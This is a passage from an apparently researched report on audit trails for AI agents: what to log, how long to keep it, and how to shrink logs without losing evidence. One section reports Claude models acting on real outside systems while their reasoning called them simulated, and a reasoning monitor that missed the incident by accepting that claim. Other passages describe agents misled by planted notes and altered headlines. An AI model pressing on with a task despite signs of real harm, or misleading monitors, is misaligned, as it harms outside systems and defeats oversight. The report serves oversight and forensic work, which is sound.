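| Without system and task information | 57% | 23% |
| Without inputs | 56% | 19% |
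| Without either | 54% | 17% |

Identifying the component at fault depends less on detailed records than identifying the step does. Chen and colleagues argue that the most important information missing from an outputs-only log is the context of each decision, which includes the exact prompt, the history visible to that component, and whatever the software inserted. Such a log may well include snippets of the model's reasoning, but investigators cannot tell from it whether a component ignored a fact or never received it. Chen and colleagues also examined Who&When, an older benchmark of 184 failures whose traces contain only outputs, and judged that developers could not reliably assign blame in at least 21% of the cases.

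A company could also keep a working copy of the whole system, so that investigators can restart the run at a suspicious step, change what the component received, and see whether the outcome changes. Replaying runs this way raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, which means the correct step was identified in six more of the 220 failures, but it barely affected component accuracy. Chen and colleagues tried only single-step replays, and more elaborate experiments may do better, but so far most of the benefit has come from the written record.

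Even with every input, output and configuration file, and the correct answer to the task, the investigator picked the right step in only about 30% of cases. In one of the three systems, Magentic-One, accuracy was 52% for failures in the last third of a run but only 8% for those in the first third, perhaps because the effects of a poor plan appear much later. The other two systems showed no such pattern.

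Zhu and Pu ran their own five models on 218 of these traces. Accuracy in finding the step where the failure began was between 9.6% and 24.3% with content and zero without it. Zhu and Pu cut the middle out of long requests, so these results are not directly comparable with the 30%. But the results support the finding that content is necessary, and they show that the 97% from the synthetic traces is a poor guide to ordinary failures.

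### What standard telemetry can hold

Zhu and Pu made the OpenTelemetry-compatible view themselves by keeping only the fields with a direct generic equivalent in OpenTelemetry's conventions, so its poor score does not mean that software following those conventions cannot record the cause of a failure. Their OpenInference-compatible view, named after a related set of conventions for AI applications, used the same fields, so the two rows of results amount to one test.

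The conventions themselves allow much more to be recorded. In OpenTelemetry's definition of a model call, the opt-in messages can hold the chat history in the order the model received it, including earlier tool calls and their results. The system instructions and the list of available tools are also opt-in fields. OpenTelemetry advises against recording the list of tools by default because it can be large, and logging software may let users filter or truncate the messages. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* also describes an optional event that can store inputs and outputs separately from the trace, which would suit a company that wants tighter access controls on content.

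A log that follows the conventions could therefore contain nearly everything in a TraceElephant trace, or little more than the names of the operation and the provider. A buyer told that a product is "OpenTelemetry-compatible" has to ask which optional fields it records. None of the fields listed for a model call is specifically for linking a label to the record it stands for, which was the link that mattered in the order example. Developers would have to add such a field or hope that the messages contain the information. The conventions may still change. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and had made no official release from it by August 21.

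### Longer records and poorer readings

A fuller record can also make the source of a failure harder to find. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) finds that language models tend to become less accurate at assigning blame as traces get longer, and attributes this to redundant and irrelevant material that hides the evidence.

This is weaker support for short records than it appears, because it compares different failures, and a long run may be harder to diagnose than a short one. Their main tests also used Who&When, whose traces are long because they have many steps, not because each step is recorded in detail. When Chen and colleagues held the run fixed and added detail, accuracy rose. Still, the distraction seems real, since four of Zhu and Pu's models did as well or better when they couldn't see the tool state.

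Zhang and colleagues respond to the problem by filtering the trace when someone reads it. Their filter, DuoTrace, works in four steps:

1. A neural network learns to reproduce the steps of successful runs.
2. Given a failed run, it tries to reproduce each step, and a large error marks the step as unusual.
3. The filter raises the score of any step that looks much stranger than the one that called it.
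4. It passes the top 20% of steps, with the steps directly before and after them in the chain of calls, to a language model that assigns the blame.

This raised step accuracy by an average of 7.7 percentage points across six attribution methods. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 16.3% to 29.9%, and the best combination reached 50.0%. One model used about 73% fewer tokens on the longer traces. Simpler filters, such as keeping steps that contain words like "error" or "failed", did worse.

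A company has reasons to store the full trace even if a fifth of the steps is enough for a better diagnosis. The filter's top 20% omitted the responsible step in 7 of the 184 failures, although some of those steps may have returned as neighbours of other steps. An investigator with the full trace can widen the search when the first answer looks wrong. Zhang and colleagues also concede that the filter finds unusual steps, not causes, so it may drop a harmful step that resembles normal behaviour. And it scores steps after the run has failed, while a company usually has to decide what to store before anyone knows that an investigation will be necessary.

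In the same experiments, Zhang and colleagues blanked a random 20% of the content fields. Accuracy fell by an average of 8.6 points without the filter and 4.7 points with it, and filtered traces with missing fields still gave better results than complete traces without a filter. Filtering can therefore make up for modest random losses. But privacy rules and storage limits tend to remove the same kind of field from every event, and that kind of loss hurt results in Zhu and Pu's tests.

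### Different questions about the same action

Another advantage of filtering at reading time is that the reader already knows the question. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran et al., 2026) introduces A3Bench, a benchmark of 1,396 audit questions about simulated agent runs. The questions cover which policy an action rested on, where a value in it came from, how a failure spread, and what led to unsafe behaviour. In one example, an agent cancels a flight reservation. An auditor who asks why the agent was allowed to cancel needs the airline's policy and the later steps that applied it, while one who asks where the reservation number came from needs the customer's request.

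The method analyses the history with small open models, so it also works when the model that took the action is available only through a provider's interface. For the question about the reservation number, it generates an alternative in which the agent proceeds without committing to that number. It then measures which parts of the history most affect a small model's preference between the real action and the alternative, and gives extra weight to text related to the question. Three small models do this separately. If their results differ on the most likely source, another model chooses among their leading candidates.

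On 1,041 questions held back for testing, this approach found the right source 64.5% of the time, slightly more often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 (60.4%), the best frontier model that Liu and colleagues asked directly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly better at recovering the steps between source and action.

In another experiment, which bears more directly on what to keep, they held the run and the action fixed and replaced the question with a different valid one. The method's score for ranking the original source fell from 0.67 to 0.36, where 1 means it always ranks that source first. Its score for ranking the source that the new question called for was 0.70. So an event that is irrelevant to one question can be the answer to another. Liu and colleagues trace only the visible history, so their results don't show what influenced the model internally. Each question also has exactly one labelled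 source, so the results don't cover cases like the refund with two independent grounds.

Nian and colleagues proved that a missing field can make it impossible to determine whether an agent broke a rule. Suppose an agent may not contact an outside service after reading health data unless it first removes the names. The log shows that the agent read a file at 10:02 and called an outside service at 10:03, but the logging software never records what class of data a file contains. An investigator therefore can't tell from this log whether the file held patients' records or a cafeteria menu. The models had the same problem with the matched pairs, because a lawful run and an unlawful one can leave the same record.

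Restoring the missing field does not guarantee an answer. If the log now identifies the file as health data but shows no step that removed the names, the agent may have skipped that step, or the software may have failed to record it. Nian and colleagues suggest that markers for the start and end of each phase could distinguish the two cases, but they treat this as an open problem. They also propose measuring the fraction of an organisation's rules for which investigators can determine compliance from its records. A company could measure this for its log format before any incident, while it can still add fields.

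### Whether to keep the model's reasoning

Many models write out reasoning before they act, and this text looks like the most direct evidence of why an agent did something. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) shows that it can be useful but can also badly mislead investigators. The paper covers Anthropic's investigation of tests in which its Claude models acted on real outside systems after being told they were in a simulation.

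Anthropic published its first report on July 30, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. The report treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models' reasoning repeatedly described the outside systems as simulated. In September, the company withdrew that interpretation and said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on Claude's statements.

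The rest of the transcripts made the correction possible. Investigators showed each tool result from Claude Mythos 5's run, without the surrounding context, to a fresh copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly said so in its reasoning for about 1% of its actions. If Anthropic had kept the reasoning but not the tool results, it could not have made this comparison, and the July interpretation would have been much harder to challenge.

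The investigators also restarted the model from saved points in the transcript with altered evidence. At one point, stronger signs that the system was real raised the share of replies acknowledging that possibility from about 11% to 88%, but did not significantly change what the model did. An explicit statement that the host was on the public internet did stop the original course of action. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing its task. This kind of test requires the exact text in the model's context and continued access to the same model.

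Pausing the transcript to question the model gave less stable evidence, because its answers changed with the wording of the questions and after compaction. Shortly before the second compaction, the model almost never acknowledged that its actions might have real effects, but just afterwards it did so in about 40% of its answers. An investigator who did not know where the compactions occurred could easily mistake this jump for a response to some other event in the run.

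Anthropic still trusts written reasoning and follow-up answers most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It describes its readings of the model's internal activity as weak evidence. But automated reviewers can also take written reasoning at face value. When Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads reasoning text, it missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

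Reasoning text is therefore worth keeping alongside the inputs and tool results, though it records only what the model wrote and doesn't prove what caused its behaviour. If an organisation must choose between them, the experiments support keeping the inputs and the choices made. Chen and colleagues found large losses when inputs were missing, even where outputs remained, and Zhu and Pu's models found the origins of most failures from a record of choices without explanations.

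Many organisations will not have the full reasoning to keep. Anthropic was studying its own models, whereas a company that uses a model through a provider's interface can store only what the provider returns. If the provider returns a summary of the reasoning, the company's audit trail contains summarised provenance from the start, and the provider keeps any original only for its own retention period. The company could question the model again or rerun an edited transcript for as long as the provider offers that version, but it could not examine the model's internal activity without access to the model.

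Finding the relevant transcripts was also difficult. Anthropic's July search missed a set of runs that also had internet access, which the company found in August while assembling files for an outside investigator. These runs included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe. Under a six-month retention period, the January transcript would probably have been deleted before anyone knew to look for it.

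## Deleting records after a fixed period

The simplest way to shorten an audit trail is to delete every record when it reaches a fixed age. Nobody has to judge which events matter, and software can enforce the rule without supervision. Enough is left for an investigation only if someone stops the deletion before the record of the origin step reaches that age.

### The condition a retention period must meet

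Suppose a harm came L days after its origin step, someone noticed it D days later, and the organisation stopped deleting records R days after that. The record of the origin step is then L + D + R days old. If the organisation deletes records at age W, that record survives only if

W ≥ L + D + R.

The record of the harm is L days younger than the record of its cause, so it survives if W ≥ D + R. If the retention period is between D + R and L + D + R, the record of the harm survives but the record of its cause is deleted.

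Take the refund agent again, with L = 40, D = 150, R = 10 and W = 183, which is about six months.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The agent reads a customer's false claim and saves it as a note |
| 40 | The agent relies on the note and pays a refund |
| 183 | The software deletes the records of day 0 |
| 190 | An accountant questions the payment |
| 200 | The company stops all deletion |
| 223 | The record of the payment would have reached its deletion date |

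On day 200 the record of the payment is 160 days old and intact. Investigators can see the tool call, the approval and the prompt containing the note. But the record of the session in which the agent read the customer's email was deleted 17 days ago, so they cannot tell whether the note came from a manager, a customer or the agent's own mistake. Reacting faster to the accountant's question would not have helped, because even with R = 0 the company needed to keep records for 190 days. To still have the session record, the company would have had to keep records for 17 days longer or notice the payment 17 days sooner.

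A company has to choose W without knowing L or D for future incidents. It can use past investigations as a guide, but they will probably lead it to underestimate L. If the origin record had already expired, investigators never learned when the failure began, so the longest delays are missing from the company's figures.

### Why memory lengthens the delay

An agent that starts each task with an empty context and leaves nothing behind can carry an error only until the task ends, so L is usually minutes or hours. Long-term memory removes that limit, because a false note can go unused for months before the agent retrieves it to answer a customer's question.

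*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fictional trading agent that reads an altered headline about Nvidia on Day 1 and stores the belief that the company's outlook is positive. The agent orders 2,000 shares on Day 3 and another 1,000 on Day 5, and a loss prompts a review on Day 9. If the firm kept records for seven days, reviewers would still have both orders, but the eight-day-old record of the headline would be gone. Ren and colleagues also point out that an agent's memory can be corrupted without triggering a firm's risk controls, which would lengthen D as well.

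Delays add up when information passes through several sessions. An agent may write a note in one session, copy it into a customer's file in another, and act on the file in a third. Three gaps of 8.8 days, the typical length in Khan and Kumar's coding sessions, would put the origin about 26 days before the harm.

A company can avoid guessing L by starting the retention period when a note is removed from the agent's memory. It would keep the record of the session that produced the note until then, and for W days afterward. The agent can't act on a note it no longer has, so the harm happens before the period starts, and the condition becomes W ≥ D + R. In the refund example, D + R is 160 days, so a 183-day period is enough. This works only if the log links each note to the session that wrote it, and if copies of the note in other files count as the same note.

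### Periods set by law and contract

The EU's AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping the logs of "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in hiring and credit decisions and in some regulated products, but probably not an agent that handles refunds. Article 19, reproduced by the law firm activeMind.legal, applies this duty to providers, and *Article 26*, in the European Commission's text, applies it to organisations that use the systems. Both must keep the logs under their control for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system, though other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period. Where harm tends to surface slowly, "appropriate" arguably means longer than six months. In the refund example, a company that kept its logs for only six months would lose the origin step.

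These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. A system already on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. A private company could therefore run an older high-risk agent for years without the six-month rule ever applying to it.

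The law is also vague about what the logs must contain. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires systems to be able to record events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring operation. It lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition: the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. It does not mention prompts or tool results, so a company must log them only if they count as relevant. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a logging format, designed to meet Article 12, that records hashes in place of an agent's inputs and outputs. (The draft still gives the superseded start date of August 2026.) If regulators accept such a format, a company could keep every log for six months without ever storing a prompt.

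US broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for clients or for themselves, face longer periods. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires them to keep business communications for at least three years and certain core financial records for six. Neither the SEC nor FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, has settled whether a prompt counts as a communication. Diamond and Sheridan, in *AI Prompts and Responses*, find compelling arguments on both sides, since a prompt may be just a software command or may work like an internal memo. According to FINRA's *GenAI*, monitoring "may include" storing logs of prompts and outputs, and FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* states that its observations about agents create no new requirements.

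According to Duane Morris' *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026), firms are moving towards treating AI interactions as records, even though they historically did not treat internet searches that way. Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* already recommends that firms also keep intermediate tool calls and data fetches under Rule 17a-4. By contrast, SIFMA, the industry's trade association, asks the SEC in *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules for Broker Dealers* to limit which communications firms must keep.

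How long trading firms keep an agent's provenance history matters because the records they already keep cover only part of an investigation. Ren and colleagues note that the order audit trail still shows what an agent ordered, but no longer why. Conventional trading software followed written rules that an investigator could read years later, whereas the reasons for an agent's order depend on what was in its prompt and memory that day.

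The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-21-31, issued in August 2021, required US federal agencies to keep most types of log for 12 months in searchable storage and a further 18 months in an archive. Those 30 months would easily cover the refund example. But the memorandum predates today's agents and covers conventional security logs, such as records of sign-ins, network traffic and cloud activity. Such logs may well include an agent's database query, but probably not the text that led the agent to make it.

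By contrast, the model provider's copy has the right content but is kept only briefly. Each request to a model contains the prompt, including any tool results the agent passes along. According to Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a post on a security blog, OpenAI keeps API data for 30 days by default, and not at all for customers with zero-retention terms. In the refund example, the provider would have deleted the day-0 session ten days before the agent made the payment. Darinor therefore advises companies to save the full context themselves just before each model call, in storage the agent cannot alter.

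| Source of the period | Length | Long enough for the 200-day example? | Does it reach prompts and tool results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | At least six months | Not at the minimum | Unclear, except for some biometric inputs |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | Three or six years for the main categories | Yes | Unresolved |
| M-21-31 | 30 months for most logs | Yes | Not named |
| OpenAI interface, default terms | 30 days | No | Yes, if the agent sent them to the model |
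| OpenAI interface, zero retention | None | No | Nothing kept |

### The Exchange Online intrusion

In 2023, short retention limited what some of the best-resourced investigators in the world could learn about an intrusion. That May and June, a hacking group known as Storm-0558, which investigators link to China, broke into Microsoft's cloud email service. In its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, counted 22 affected organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. It had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and used it to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in.

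The State Department discovered the intrusion through a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records access to mailboxes. The department's analysts had used the log to write an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", which fired in mid-June. The alert had produced false alarms before, and the activity could have passed for normal, but the analysts investigated. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, later imitated the attack and concluded that the intruders could not have avoided leaving entries in this log. Other victims could have found the same evidence there, but Microsoft supplied the log only to customers with a premium licence, which few if any of them had bought.

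The start of the intrusion remains uncertain. Microsoft dated the first access to May 15, but the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that it might have begun earlier, because the published date rested on logs normally kept for 30 days. When the State Department first detected the intrusion, 30-day logs would have gone back only to May 16, which is suspiciously close to the published start. This doesn't prove that the group was active earlier.

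The Commerce Department was worse off because it had no premium logs from before June 23, when Microsoft told it that it was a victim and switched the logging on. Microsoft could not supply the earlier logs because it had never collected them for customers without the licence. It first reported that the group had accessed Commerce's data on June 21, but audit logs it provided later showed access on June 6. British victims also lacked the premium logs, so the UK's National Cyber Security Centre struggled to check what Microsoft said about earlier activity.

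Nobody has explained how the group got the key, although Microsoft pursued 46 hypotheses. In September 2023, Microsoft said in a blog post that the key had probably leaked through a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails. It said the group could have reached the dump through an engineer's account it had compromised in 2021. Microsoft had no logs of the theft, which it attributed to its log retention policies. It then realised that it had found no crash dump containing the key either, but it did not correct the post until March 2024, so for six months customers judged their risk using an explanation that no surviving record supported.

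If the group stole the key during the 2021 compromise, which lasted from April to August, L was between 21 and 25 months. Logs of the theft kept for only six months would have expired long before the group opened the first mailbox. The Cyber Safety Review Board considered an unexplained key loss far more serious than an explained one, because the company cannot know whether it has fixed the vulnerability that led to the loss.

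Microsoft has since made the more detailed logs available to customers without premium licences and doubled the retention of its standard customer audit logs from 90 to 180 days. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that all cloud providers log access to customers' data at no extra charge and keep those logs for at least six months by default. For systems that hold signing keys, it recommended keeping logs for as long as a key is in use and at least two years after it expires, and it suggested ten years or more for some especially valuable logs.

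The rule for keys resembles the later clock for an agent's memory, because a key, like a note, can cause harm for as long as it works. Microsoft had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021. If the two years had started then, the logs could have been deleted in March 2023, two months before the intrusion. But the key still worked until Microsoft invalidated it in June 2023, and counting from that date would have kept the logs until June 2025.

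The victims also needed more than longer retention. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few organisations analysed the bulky mailbox log in detail, and that smaller ones would find it difficult. Noticing a harm a day sooner helps an investigator as much as keeping records a day longer, so some companies may do better to spend money on reading logs than on storing them.

### Cockpit voice recorders

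The same problem has also arisen in aviation, on a scale of hours. Cockpit voice recorders run in a loop, and the standard loop in the United States was two hours. In two well-known cases, recordings were lost in different ways.

In July 2017 an Air Canada jet approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway where four airliners were waiting, and pulled up just in time. D was too long in this case, because by the time senior managers at the airline understood how serious the incident was, the aircraft had flown again and its cockpit voice recorder had recorded over the approach. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet soon after it left Portland, Oregon. Everyone on board knew at once that something had gone wrong, so D was close to zero, and the crew landed within about 20 minutes. But R alone exceeded the retention period, because nobody cut the recorder's power in time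 and it kept running on the ground until it had overwritten the emergency.

After the San Francisco case, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, recommended 25-hour recorders. European rules already required them on new large airliners from 2021. The US aviation regulator proposed the same for newly built aircraft in late 2023, and in May 2024 Congress required airlines to refit existing passenger jets within six years.

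The Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union, objected that longer recordings would intrude on crews' privacy and make misuse more likely. The concern is reasonable, because a 25-hour loop can hold several uneventful flights, including the conversations of crews who had no part in the incident. US law forbids the safety board to publish cockpit audio, though it can release relevant parts of a transcript. Such limits reduce the harm to crews, but only deleting a recording removes the risk that it will leak. Congress evidently decided that the investigations hampered by overwritten recordings mattered more than these risks. An agent's log raises the same conflict, but it covers a much longer period, and most of the people recorded in it are customers who, unlike pilots, never accepted recording as part of their job.

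### One period, tiers and triggers

A single period for all records is easy to explain and check, but it is wasteful because it has to be long enough for the slowest and most serious failures. Suppose a company wants to keep its important records for two years. If 5% of its data is important and the rest expires after 183 days, it will store about 210 days' worth of data at any time instead of 730.

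The tiers are usually based on the consequences of each event, with payment records kept for years and records of routine steps for weeks. This fits what auditors care about, but it can reproduce the failure in the refund example. Saving a note to memory moves no money and needs no approval, so a rule applied to each event separately would put the origin step in the shortest tier and the payment in the longest. How serious the origin step was becomes clear only later, when another event uses the note.

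A better rule would assign records to tiers by their links. When the agent makes a payment, the software would trace backwards from it and move every record it finds into the payment's tier. The short period then has to cover only L, the time until the harm, and the long period covers L + D + R. With L = 40, a short period of 183 days is ample, but one of 30 days would delete the record of the note's origin before the payment could trigger the move. The rule's weakness is dependence explosion. If the payment's context contained hundreds of earlier steps, the software would move all of them and leave little in the short tier.

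Triggered retention keeps the normal period short and suspends deletion when something goes wrong. A company can suspend deletion itself, a court can require it through a legal hold, and the European Union's 2026 amendments let its AI Office order operators under its supervision to retain data needed to check their compliance. A trigger reduces R, and an automatic one can bring it close to zero. But a hold on the records of the session that made the refund would not protect those of the session that wrote the note, so a company should probably suspend deletion across the agent's whole history until someone has traced the cause.

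False alarms are a smaller problem for holds than for investigations. The State Department's alert took up analysts' time whenever it misfired. An unnecessary hold uses some storage and delays the deletion of personal data for a few weeks, so companies can trigger holds on weaker suspicions than they would investigate.

But no trigger works for an incident that nobody has recognised. Air Canada's managers left the recorder running because they did not yet know there was anything to preserve. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed until August, so a hold on the day of discovery would have protected the transcript only if the ordinary retention period had already kept it for seven months.

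## Removing redundant events from the record

A company can save space by dropping redundant events instead of deleting old records. If its storage holds 183 days of complete records, removing a tenth of the data extends that to 183 / 0.9 ≈ 203 days, just long enough for the refund example. This helps only if the record of the agent reading the customer's email is kept.

Security researchers have worked on this problem for more than a decade, using operating-system audit logs. These logs gain an entry each time a program reads or writes a file, starts another program or uses the network, and can grow by gigabytes a day on a single machine. *High Fidelity Data Reduction for Big Data Security Dependency Analyses* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2016) estimated that a bank with 200,000 computers would need between 17 petabytes of storage for six months of logs and 70 petabytes for a year. *On the Forensic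 Validity of Approximated Audit Logs* (Michael, Mink and colleagues, 2020) reports that organisations often purge such logs after a few days, and that even a simple trace through the logs they keep can take days. Most entries are repetitive, but it is hard to remove them without changing what a trace finds.

### One file, three reads

Suppose a billing program reads a price file three times and sends two invoices. Another program, the updater, changes the file once.

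| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | Billing program reads the price file |
| 2 | Billing program reads it again |
| 3 | Billing program sends invoice A |
| 4 | Updater changes the price file |
| 5 | Billing program reads the file a third time |
| 6 | Billing program sends invoice B |

An investigator discovers that someone had tampered with the updater, and wants to know which invoices it could have affected. In *Dependence-Preserving Data Compaction for Scalable Forensic Analysis*, Hossain, Wang and colleagues (2018) define a causal path as a chain of events e₁, e₂, …, eₙ, each passing information to the next, in which

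start(eᵢ) ≤ end(eᵢ₊₁)

for every neighbouring pair. The update at time 4 can reach invoice B through the read at time 5. It cannot reach invoice A, which the billing program had already sent.

| Reads left in the log | Can the update reach invoice A? | Can it reach invoice B? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 5 (complete) | No | Yes |
| 1–2 merged, and 5 | No | Yes |
| 1–5 merged | Yes (false path) | Yes |
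| 1 only | No | No (hidden path) |

Merging the reads at times 1 and 2 is safe because between them the file did not change and the billing program sent nothing. Merging all three into one read that lasts from time 1 to time 5 makes it look as though the update could have reached the billing program before it sent invoice A. Dropping the later reads as duplicates is worse, because the only remaining read happened before the update, so the investigator would clear an invoice that may be wrong.

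Software that merges events by time alone often introduces false connections. Xu and colleagues merged similar events that fell within ten seconds of each other, then ran backward traces from 20,000 randomly chosen events. In 13.9% of cases, the trace contained connections that did not exist in the original log. They warn that one false connection can add hundreds of irrelevant events as a trace continues.

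### Four rules for dropping events

The oldest method, *LogGC* (Lee, Zhang and Xu, 2013), is based on garbage collection, in which software frees memory it no longer needs. If a program creates a temporary file and later deletes it, and no other program accesses it, LogGC removes the events about that file. Traces between things that still exist should give the same answers as before the removal. *Selective logging for accurate, space efficient forensic analysis and reducible execution replay*, a dissertation that describes the system, reports that LogGC shrinks logs by an order of magnitude without making investigations less accurate.

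That saving depends on splitting each program's work into small units, as BEEP does. In logs without such units, Hossain and colleagues found that fewer than 3% of operations concerned files that were later deleted, so the rule could have saved no more than that. The rule may also remove evidence of data theft. A network connection ceases to exist once it closes, so Michael and colleagues warn that LogGC could delete the record of data leaving through it.

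Causality-preserving reduction, the method that Xu and colleagues proposed, can merge events about things that still exist. Take two events of the same type, e₁ and e₂, that both carry information from u to v. The rule merges them if

(a) no event bringing information into u overlaps the period from end(e₁) to end(e₂), and

(b) no event carrying information out of v overlaps the period from start(e₁) to start(e₂).

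In the billing example, u is the price file and v is the billing program. The pair of reads at times 1 and 2 meets both conditions, but the pair at times 2 and 5 fails (a) because of the update and (b) because of invoice A. After the removal, backward and forward traces from any event still find the same objects and connections. On a month of logs from 31 computers, the rule removed 56% of the data on average, and none of the 20,000 test traces gained a false connection. On databases, it removed only 21% on Linux and 31% on Windows. A looser version, which ignores the order of events within a burst of activity by one program, raised the average reduction to 70% but added false connections to about 0.2% of traces.

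Hossain and colleagues consider Xu's rule stricter than investigations need. If a program keeps reading one file and writing to another, each write prevents the reads before and after it from being merged, even if the file being read never changes. Their full dependence rule instead keeps a read or write only if it gives its target a new ancestor, meaning something that could not have influenced the target before. Backward traces still find the same objects from any starting point. Forward traces do too if they start from an object at a moment when it gained an ancestor, which is when it could have become compromised.

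The source dependence rule drops more events by tracking only where information entered the system, such as a network connection or a file that existed before logging began. It supports the usual investigation, in which an analyst traces back to an entry point and then forward to find the damage. However, it may change the path between the entry point and the damage, which can make an attack harder to interpret.

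Across five sets of logs, full dependence reduced the number of events by an average factor of 7, source dependence by 9.2, and Xu's rule by 1.8. Traces of five staged attacks contained the same objects before and after the redundant events were removed.

*NodeMerge* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2018) exploits a different kind of repetition, which is that programs tend to load the same libraries and settings every time they start. A Perl script, for example, may start by reading the same eight files. NodeMerge learns such sets and replaces the individual reads with a single reference to a template that lists the files. Since nothing writes to these files, they can only be the start of a path, so merging them keeps the links between other objects intact, though the log loses the order of the reads. If a program later changes one of the files, NodeMerge deletes the templates that contain it.

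On logs from 75 computers, NodeMerge cut storage by a factor of 33.7 on a data analytics server, which constantly started the same programs, but by a factor of only 4.2 on most other machines. The reduction did not change the results of backward traces from 11,587 random events. An attacker could still plant a malicious file and wait until the system treats it as an old read-only file, though Tang and colleagues point out that the attacker could also wait for old logs to be routinely deleted.

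### How much evidence survives

The designers of these methods tested them mainly on attacks and queries they had chosen themselves. Michael and colleagues carried out an independent comparison, for which they reimplemented every method above except NodeMerge. They measured the share of evidence that survives as

1 − |E \ E′| / |E|,

where E is the set of events that ought to survive and E′ is the set that does. The choice of E depends on what kind of attacker the investigator expects:

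- Lossless validity counts every event, because an attacker might send signals through the timing of ordinary operations.
- Causality-preserving validity counts only events that carry a distinct flow of information, which is enough if the attacker uses ordinary files and connections.
- Attack-preserving validity narrows this to flows that belong to the attack and not to the program's normal behaviour.

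The paper also introduces LogApprox, a method that learns which groups of similarly named files a program normally uses and treats each group as one file. It keeps unusual file activity and all process and network events.

| Method | Data removed from a shared test log | Attack evidence kept in six attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Xu's rule | 23% | 100% |
| LogGC | 38% | 96–99% |
| LogApprox | 65% | 100% |
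| Full and source dependence | 85% and 91% | 7–94% |

LogApprox's perfect score calls for some caution because Michael and colleagues designed both the method and the measure. When they counted all distinct information flows, LogApprox kept only 36% in its worst case, while Xu's rule still kept them all. LogApprox's usefulness therefore depends on how accurately it identifies a program's normal behaviour.

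In two of the six attacks, the dependence rules kept between 7% and 17% of the attack evidence. This is consistent with Hossain and colleagues' proof that their rules preserve the results of traces, because the proof concerns which objects a trace reaches, whereas Michael and colleagues also count repeated flows between objects that are already linked. Suppose the updater had also written the price file at time 0 and had received no new information since. The billing program would already depend on the updater, so the full dependence rule would drop both the update at time 4 and the read at time 5. A trace would correctly link both invoices to the updater, but could not show that the prices might have changed between them.

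Six attacks are a small sample, and Michael and colleagues worked from published descriptions because they lacked the original code. They also concede that an investigator may not need the missing events. They suggest that when storage is limited, a sparse record of a long period may be more useful than a detailed record of a short one, because it can still reveal an attack's root cause.

### Shrinking the log without dropping events

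A company may be able to save as much space by storing the same events more compactly. Ying, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DEHYDRATOR*, describe a system that does this in three steps:

1. It replaces repeated text with short numbers, and replaces each timestamp with its distance from the earliest one. If the earliest is 1522706824, then 1522706865 becomes 41.
2. It gathers all the events that flow into an object into one record, so that shared details appear only once.
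3. It trains a neural network to reproduce these records, and stores corrections for the network's mistakes.

Dehydrator cut storage by 84.55% across seven datasets with more than a billion log entries. Ying and colleagues object to pruning because nobody can guarantee that every later task will work without the removed events. Ransomware detection, for example, relies heavily on the file reads and writes that pruning tends to remove.

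Dehydrator is lossless only for the fields it extracts. These are each event's source, destination, time and type of operation, though users can add others. The method suits archives better than logs in constant use because training the network takes time.

Results from Hossain and colleagues also support trying compact storage first. Their compact log format made files 8 times smaller before they removed any redundant events. Removing events under the full dependence rule as well made the files 35.3 times smaller, a further factor of about 4.4. A company could therefore encode its records compactly first and drop events only if the records still take up too much space.

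### Which repeats matter in an agent's trace

The experiments above all used operating-system logs, so their savings may not carry over to agent logs. An operating system produces huge numbers of tiny events, whereas much of an agent's log consists of prompts and tool results. The rules also assume that the log contains the links a trace will follow. *When is logging sufficient* (2025) points out that most research has concentrated on filtering existing logs, with few specific recommendations about what to log.

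Repeated reads are the easiest case. An operating-system log shows when a program changes a file, but an agent's log usually does not show when somebody edits a web page. The logging software therefore has to compare what the agent received. Suppose the agent fetches the company's refund policy three times, and the hashes of the results are

h₁ = h₂ ≠ h₃.

The software can store the text from the first two fetches once, but must keep the third text separately. It should also keep the time of every fetch. The agent may have fetched the page again because compaction had removed the text from its context. If the record showed only a single merged read, a reader could wrongly conclude that the policy was in the model's context throughout.

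Writes need the same care. Operating-system logs do not normally contain what a program wrote, so the full dependence rule loses no content when it drops a repeated write. But it can lose content when applied to an agent's memory. If an agent saves a note allowing a refund and later changes it to forbid the refund, the rule could drop the second write as a repeat, even though it reverses the first.

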